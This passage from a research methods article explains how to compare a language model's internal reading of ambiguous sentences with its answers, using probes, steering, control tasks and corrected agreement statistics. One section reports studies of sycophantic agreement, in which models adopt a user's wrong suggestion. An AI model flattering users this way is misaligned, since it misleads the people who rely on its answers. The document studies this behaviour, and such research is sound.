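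They also trained one classifier on the final vector and another on the output scores, to test whether the vector contained more information. On the last checkpoint's errors, they found no advantage for the vector. This is weak evidence that the scores contain everything the vector does, because neither classifier worked well. The vector classifier was right 14.0 per cent of the time and the score classifier 18.1 per cent, while picking one of the six listed tasks at random would give 16.7 per cent. The researchers had only 20 training examples for each possible task and tested the classifiers on new wording.

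Steering gave clearer results. At the last checkpoint, pushing the model's vector towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while pushing it in a random direction corrected 21. At step 8,000, pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 56 of 298 errors, but pushing towards the known correct answer corrected 239. Since steering could already change the model's answers by then, the probe's answer was probably often wrong, although the saved totals can't confirm this. As with other interventions, these results don't show that the model normally uses the same direction.

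To examine later training stages, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared four public versions of OLMo-2-7B. Wrong answers fell from 194 of 400 in the pretrained model to 58 after instruction tuning, then changed little, to 49 after preference training and 48 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7 to 95.3 per cent with instruction tuning and then levelled off. But no task in the list is more agreeable than another, so these results hardly test the conjecture. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of each training method, and some of the study's data and code aren't public.

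Training can also make the answers worse. As another OLMo model learned to write code through reinforcement learning, its accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59 to 51 per cent over 2,400 steps. One analysis found no clear trend in the accuracy of probes trained afresh at each checkpoint, while another found a fall from 86.4 to 79.2 per cent. The accuracy of a probe trained only at the start fell further, to 71.4 per cent. Anyone who reuses an old probe after an update could therefore mistake its loss of accuracy for a loss of information in the model.

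A study of stated opinions provides the best evidence that training after pretraining makes models more agreeable. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, selected science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. They patched attention heads and found that some carried the suggestion before heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved an answer. Replacing the outputs of four of the early heads with those from a run without the suggestion cut agreement from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

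Most of these heads were already active in the pretrained model, and seven of the ten strongest were the same before and after the later training. However, the average effect of the tuned model's top ten had more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the original answer. The influence of a suggested answer therefore increased, while the average effect of the ten strongest answer-retrieving heads was almost unchanged, at 0.117 and 0.118.

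This comparison still doesn't confirm the conjecture. In it, Chen and colleagues replaced the user's opinion with a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)", because "I" has no fixed referent for a pretrained model. The comparison also covers all the training after pretraining at once, so the effect may not come from preference training. And following a suggestion differs from a constant "yes" bias, since a user can also suggest that the answer is "no".

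Other evidence on preference training is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a study of nine models by Tjuatja and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models less sensitive to wording changes that bias people but more sensitive to other changes. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could train copies of one model with and without a reward for agreement and track their margins on the same questions. If the reward causes the bias, the rewarded copy's average margin should move towards "yes" while the ranking stays about the same.

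## How to measure divergence on a set of ambiguous prompts

Neither Li and colleagues nor Hanna and Mueller compared a model's internal preferences with its answers sentence by sentence. The comparison takes careful preparation but no new tools, and anyone who can run an open-weight model can do it with a few hundred sentences.

### Sentences with a known reading

To check both measures, the researcher also needs clear versions of each ambiguous sentence. For the balcony sentence, agreement between noun and verb provides them:

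| Version | Who was on the balcony? |
|---|---|
| the servant of the actress who was on the balcony | either |
| the servants of the actresses who were on the balcony | either |
| the servant of the actresses who was on the balcony | the servant |
| the servants of the actress who were on the balcony | the servants |
| the servants of the actress who was on the balcony | the actress |
| the servant of the actresses who were on the balcony | the actresses |

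All six have the same number of words. Neither a plural noun nor "were" reveals the reading by itself, so a probe can't succeed by detecting one word, as it could with the telescope sentences. Other items should use pairs like "the neighbour of the lawyer" and "the lawyer of the neighbour", so that a general preference for lawyers favours high and low attachment equally often.

Close matching also makes interventions more effective. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed directions that make Qwen3-4B decline to answer. They computed one from 64 pairs of questions, such as "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" and the same question about "the 2006 film". Directions from matched pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from questions collected from separate sources. But deleting "2006" also shortens the question,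 so length could still have influenced the result. Replacing "2006" with a word like "famous" would avoid this.

### Fixing both measures in advance

The researcher should choose the internal measure, the layer and the word position before looking at any answers. With dozens of layers to choose from, a researcher who chose afterward could easily find one where the measured reading differs from the answers by chance.

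Even choosing the layer with the best probe can be arbitrary. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on tasks such as tracking nested brackets and found probes with perfect accuracy at two to four neighbouring layers. In one model, the layer that scored best varied between training runs. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14 per cent at one of these layers but not at all at the other. Jiang's rule is to take the shallowest layer where the probe is within half a percentage point of its best accuracy.

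If the internal measure compares continuations, the clear sentences can also be used to set its zero point. Suppose the score is the log-probability of a continuation about the servant minus the log-probability of a continuation about the actress, and it is 1.4 for the clear servant version, 0.2 for the clear actress version and 0.5 for the ambiguous sentence. All three scores are positive, perhaps because the servant, as the victim, is the more likely topic of the next sentence. The midpoint between the clear versions is 0.8, so the ambiguous sentence's score of 0.5 is closer to the actress reading.

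The question should come after the sentence, where it can't affect the sentence's vectors, and the text before the sentence should be the same for both measures.

Each item needs questions about both nouns. If $z$ is a logit, the answers to "Was the servant on the balcony?" and "Was the actress on the balcony?" give the score

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})_{\text{servant}} - (z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})_{\text{actress}}\right]$$

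With margins of 3.0 and 2.0, the model says "yes" to both questions, but $a$ is 0.5, which favours the servant. A constant lean towards "yes" cancels out in $a$. The researcher should add a who-question, asked with the options in both orders, and at least one paraphrase of each question. The model's replies are worth keeping too, since users see those and not $a$.

### A hundred invented items

Suppose the researcher has recorded both preferences for 100 ambiguous sentences:

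| | Answer fits reading A | Answer fits reading B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal measure favours A | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Internal measure favours B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The measure and the answer differ on 25 + 15 = 40 items. Totals of 70 and 60 alone don't determine this number, because they are compatible with anything from 10 to 70 differences.

If the answers had nothing to do with the internal measure, the two would still agree on a share of $0.70 \times 0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.54$ of the items. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with this figure:

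$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} = 0.13$$

Knowing the preferred reading therefore hardly helps predict the answer. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the data don't rule out that the two are unrelated.

However, kappa also depends on how common each outcome is, so it is not a rate of divergence. For this reason, *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports it beside two alternatives, a prevalence-adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1. For the invented items, these are 0.20 and 0.27, which are also low. Researchers should report the disagreement rate and the full table with whichever statistic they choose.

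### Correcting for measurement error

Some of the 40 differences may be measurement errors. If each measure gives the wrong reading for 10 per cent of the clear sentences, and the errors are independent, then the measures would differ on 18 per cent of prompts even if the preferred reading always matched the answer. This is the probability that exactly one measure is wrong, $2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.18$.

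When the two really differ, the measures show it only if both are right or both are wrong, with a probability of 0.82. If $D$ is the true rate of divergence, then

$$0.40 = 0.82D + 0.18(1 - D), \qquad D = \frac{0.40 - 0.18}{1 - 0.36} \approx 0.34$$

This is a case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents the correction for a different problem, estimating how often a language model's output is correct when another model grades it.

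The corrected figure is quite uncertain. With 100 items, the 95 per cent interval for the observed rate is roughly 30 to 50 per cent, which becomes 19 to 49 per cent after the correction. The corrected interval treats the error rates as exact, although they are also estimates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in the error rates by drawing 200,000 plausible combinations of the observed rate and the error rates. In its application, the final interval included zero, so the corrected result couldn't support a headline claim.

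The correction also depends heavily on the size of the errors:

| Error rate of each measure | Apparent disagreement with no divergence | Corrected rate when 40% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 38% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 20% | 32% | 22% |
| 30% | 42% | −12.5% |

The last result is impossible, so the assumed errors don't fit the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, and here the denominator has fallen to 0.16.

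The calculation assumes the same error rates for clear and ambiguous sentences. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the correction goes wrong if the items used to estimate errors are easier than the target items. The clear sentences probably are easier here, because ambiguous ones tend to produce small margins that noise can reverse. Adding sentences in which plausibility only weakly favours one noun would show how fast errors increase as cues weaken.

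The two measures' errors may also not be independent. If both measures always erred on the same sentences, no false disagreement would arise and the estimate would stay at 40 per cent, whereas it would be 33 per cent if they never erred together. The clear sentences can show whether the errors are independent, since independent errors of 10 per cent should coincide on about one sentence in a hundred.

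The formula also assumes that error rates are the same for both readings. Suppose the internal measure is perfect and the answers are wrong on 20 per cent of sentences that mean B but on none that mean A. False disagreement is then 6 per cent if 30 of the 100 items favour B, and 14 per cent if 70 do. When error rates differ between readings, the researcher has to correct the whole table using separate rates for each reading.

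Even if these assumptions hold, the correction treats a wrong answer to a clear sentence as noise, when it may be a real divergence in which the model represents the correct reading internally but replies with the other one. The model may also have no preferred reading of an ambiguous sentence, in which case there is nothing for a measure to get wrong. Researchers should therefore also report the uncorrected rate, and choose in advance a range around the midpoint in which items count as undecided.

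### Control tasks for probes

If the internal measure is a probe, its accuracy may come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and training a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

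They applied the test to probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was no less accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo's vectors encode.

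For the balcony sentences, the researcher could give each pair of nouns a random label of "high" or "low" and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The same pairs have to appear in both the training and the test sentences, or memorising the labels would not help the probe on the test. Longer prompts need a different way of assigning labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned the random labels by position in the text, because a probe could use a vector's position in the chain of reasoning.

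*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a model's vectors may contain what the control task needs, such as the identity of each word, so success on that task isn't entirely due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy.

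Neither method detects a confound that correlates with the labels, such as a difference in length between ambiguous and clear questions. The researcher also needs a baseline classifier that receives only the length and words of each question.

### Removing the probed information

A selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information by removing it and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

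A probe on BERT's vectors identified the starts of phrases with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always giving the more common label. Removing this information from the vectors changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent, so the later computation evidently didn't depend on it.

Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy from 94.1 to 7.1 per cent. But the method deleted 738 directions, and deleting the same number at random cut accuracy to 12.3 per cent, so most of the loss would have occurred without targeting grammatical relations. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property probably caused the loss. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent.

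More precise methods now exist. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the original method reduced accuracy less than random deletion for two of three properties. Mean projection, which deletes directions computed from each class's average vector, needed only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Deleting them reduced accuracy to 79.5 per cent, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0. A third method, LEACE, gave similar results and is proven to remove all linear information about the property.

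Deleting too little is also a risk. Suppose a vector stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe but leaves the information in place. Jiang found this in practice, since a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the first in every case checked. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, but deleting enough directions to make new probes fail reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine cases out of ten. Random deletions of equal size reduced it by less than 4 per cent.

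For ambiguous sentences, the researcher would remove the information about attachment and then ask the questions about the clear versions. If the answers still distinguish the servant from the actress, they don't depend on what the researcher removed. They could still depend on copies of that information at other words or in other layers, or on information that a linear probe can't read.

### Changing the reading inside the model

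The most direct test is to push the model towards one reading and check whether its answer changes to match. The researcher subtracts the average vector for the clear actress versions from the average for the clear servant versions. They then add the difference while the model processes the ambiguous sentence, and record how both the continuations and the answers change. Replacing every vector of the sentence with those of a clear version would prove little, because that amounts to changing the sentence.

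Suppose the push moves the continuation score by 1.5 towards the servant. If the answer score moves by 1.2, the answer follows the internal reading. If it moves by 0.1, the answer is largely independent of that reading, at least for this direction. If neither score moves, the probe may have detected something the model doesn't use, or the push may have been too weak.

Both adding and removing a feature is better than only removing it. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an assistant's personas, removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it, since other features could carry the same information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that removing a feature tests whether it is necessary under the tested conditions, while adding its direction tests whether it is sufficient. However, adding the direction may bypass the computation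 that would normally produce the feature.

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disturb the model, so the effect should be compared with that of random vectors of the same length. Itai and colleagues found that random vectors had no effect on how often Qwen3-4B abstained. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector reduced the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. One random vector is therefore not enough for a comparison, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the average of ten random sets when it removes components.

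A direction can pass this test and still affect more than the reading. Itai and colleagues' direction for ambiguous questions also changed how often the model declined other kinds of question, which suggests that it partly represents declining in general. For the balcony sentence, a useful check is whether the push also changes answers to a question unrelated to the ambiguity, such as "Did someone shoot the servant?"

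### When two internal measures disagree

A second internal measure, such as the parse probe that Hanna and Mueller used alongside next-word probabilities, protects against a result that only one method produces. If the two measures disagree, the researcher shouldn't keep only the one that diverges from the answers.

If two measures disagree, their results on clear sentences may show that one is less accurate. If both are accurate on clear sentences and disagree only on ambiguous ones, the model may have no single preferred reading, or it may store different information at different words, as Ding found after garden-path sentences. Divergence then has to be reported separately for each measure.

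The disagreement between the internal measures is also a useful baseline. If they differ from each other on 35 of the 100 items, it is unremarkable for one of them to differ from the answers on 40. The researcher can then measure divergence on the 65 items where the internal measures agree. If the answers fit the other reading on 20 of these, the divergence rate is 31 per cent, but it applies only to sentences with a relatively clear internal preference.

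### Closed models

Researchers can make some of these measurements when a company provides only a model's replies. If it also provides probabilities, they can calculate the margins between answers and use unambiguous sentences to correct a misplaced threshold, much as Villuri and colleagues did with logical conclusions.

A researcher who can see only a model's text output can estimate its preferred reading by sampling completions. Aina and Linzen did this with GPT-2 and an older recurrent model in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021). They generated 100 completions of each unfinished sentence and used an automatic parser to sort them by reading. For fragments such as "Even though the band left the party", an average of 3 per cent of GPT-2's completions made "the party" the subject of a new clause. With a comma after "left", nearly all did. The parser's labels agreed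 well with human annotators' labels (a kappa of 0.86 for these fragments).

For a complete ambiguous sentence, such as "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony," the researcher could sample the next sentence and record whether it implies that the servant or the actress was on the balcony. Many samples won't imply either, and the researcher should report how many. The researcher also has to instruct a chat model to continue the text, so its preferred reading and its final answer are both measured through prompts.

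A preference of 60 in 100 samples has a margin of error of about 10 points. A model that says "yes" 99.9 per cent of the time will usually give 100 identical replies, so sampling can hide differences between items. Villuri and colleagues also found that changing the wording could switch the same model from always answering YES to always answering NO. Without access to internal states, a researcher can show that continuations and answers differ, and can vary the wording, the context or the order of options. They can't test whether the answer depends on an internal reading.

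### Observations that separate the explanations

More than one explanation may apply to the same model, and several can predict the same disagreement rate. The observations below are more useful for telling them apart:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The disagreement is no larger than errors on clear sentences predict. | It is clearly larger, and the same items differ again with new wordings. |
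| No preferred reading | The differences occur mostly where the internal score is near its midpoint. | They are just as common where the internal score is large. |
| Separate components for parsing and answering | Pushing the internal reading changes continuations but not answers. | The same push changes both in the same direction. |
| Context used too late | Copying a word's later vector into an earlier layer brings the answer into line. | The copied vector has no effect, or the disagreement is equally large at every layer. |
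| Question wording | Paraphrases change the answer while the internal measure stays the same. | The answer is stable across wordings and formats. |
| Response bias | The model gives the same reply to opposite questions, and the divergence disappears in the balanced score. | The replies reverse with the question, and the divergence remains in the balanced score. |
| Averaging over readings | One set of weights predicts the answers to several questions about a sentence. | No set of weights fits, or the divergence occurs when each reading allows only one answer. |
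| A word treated as a mistake, in temporary ambiguities | Answers that fit the ruled-out reading increase when the surrounding text contains more errors. | Errors in the surrounding text make no difference. |
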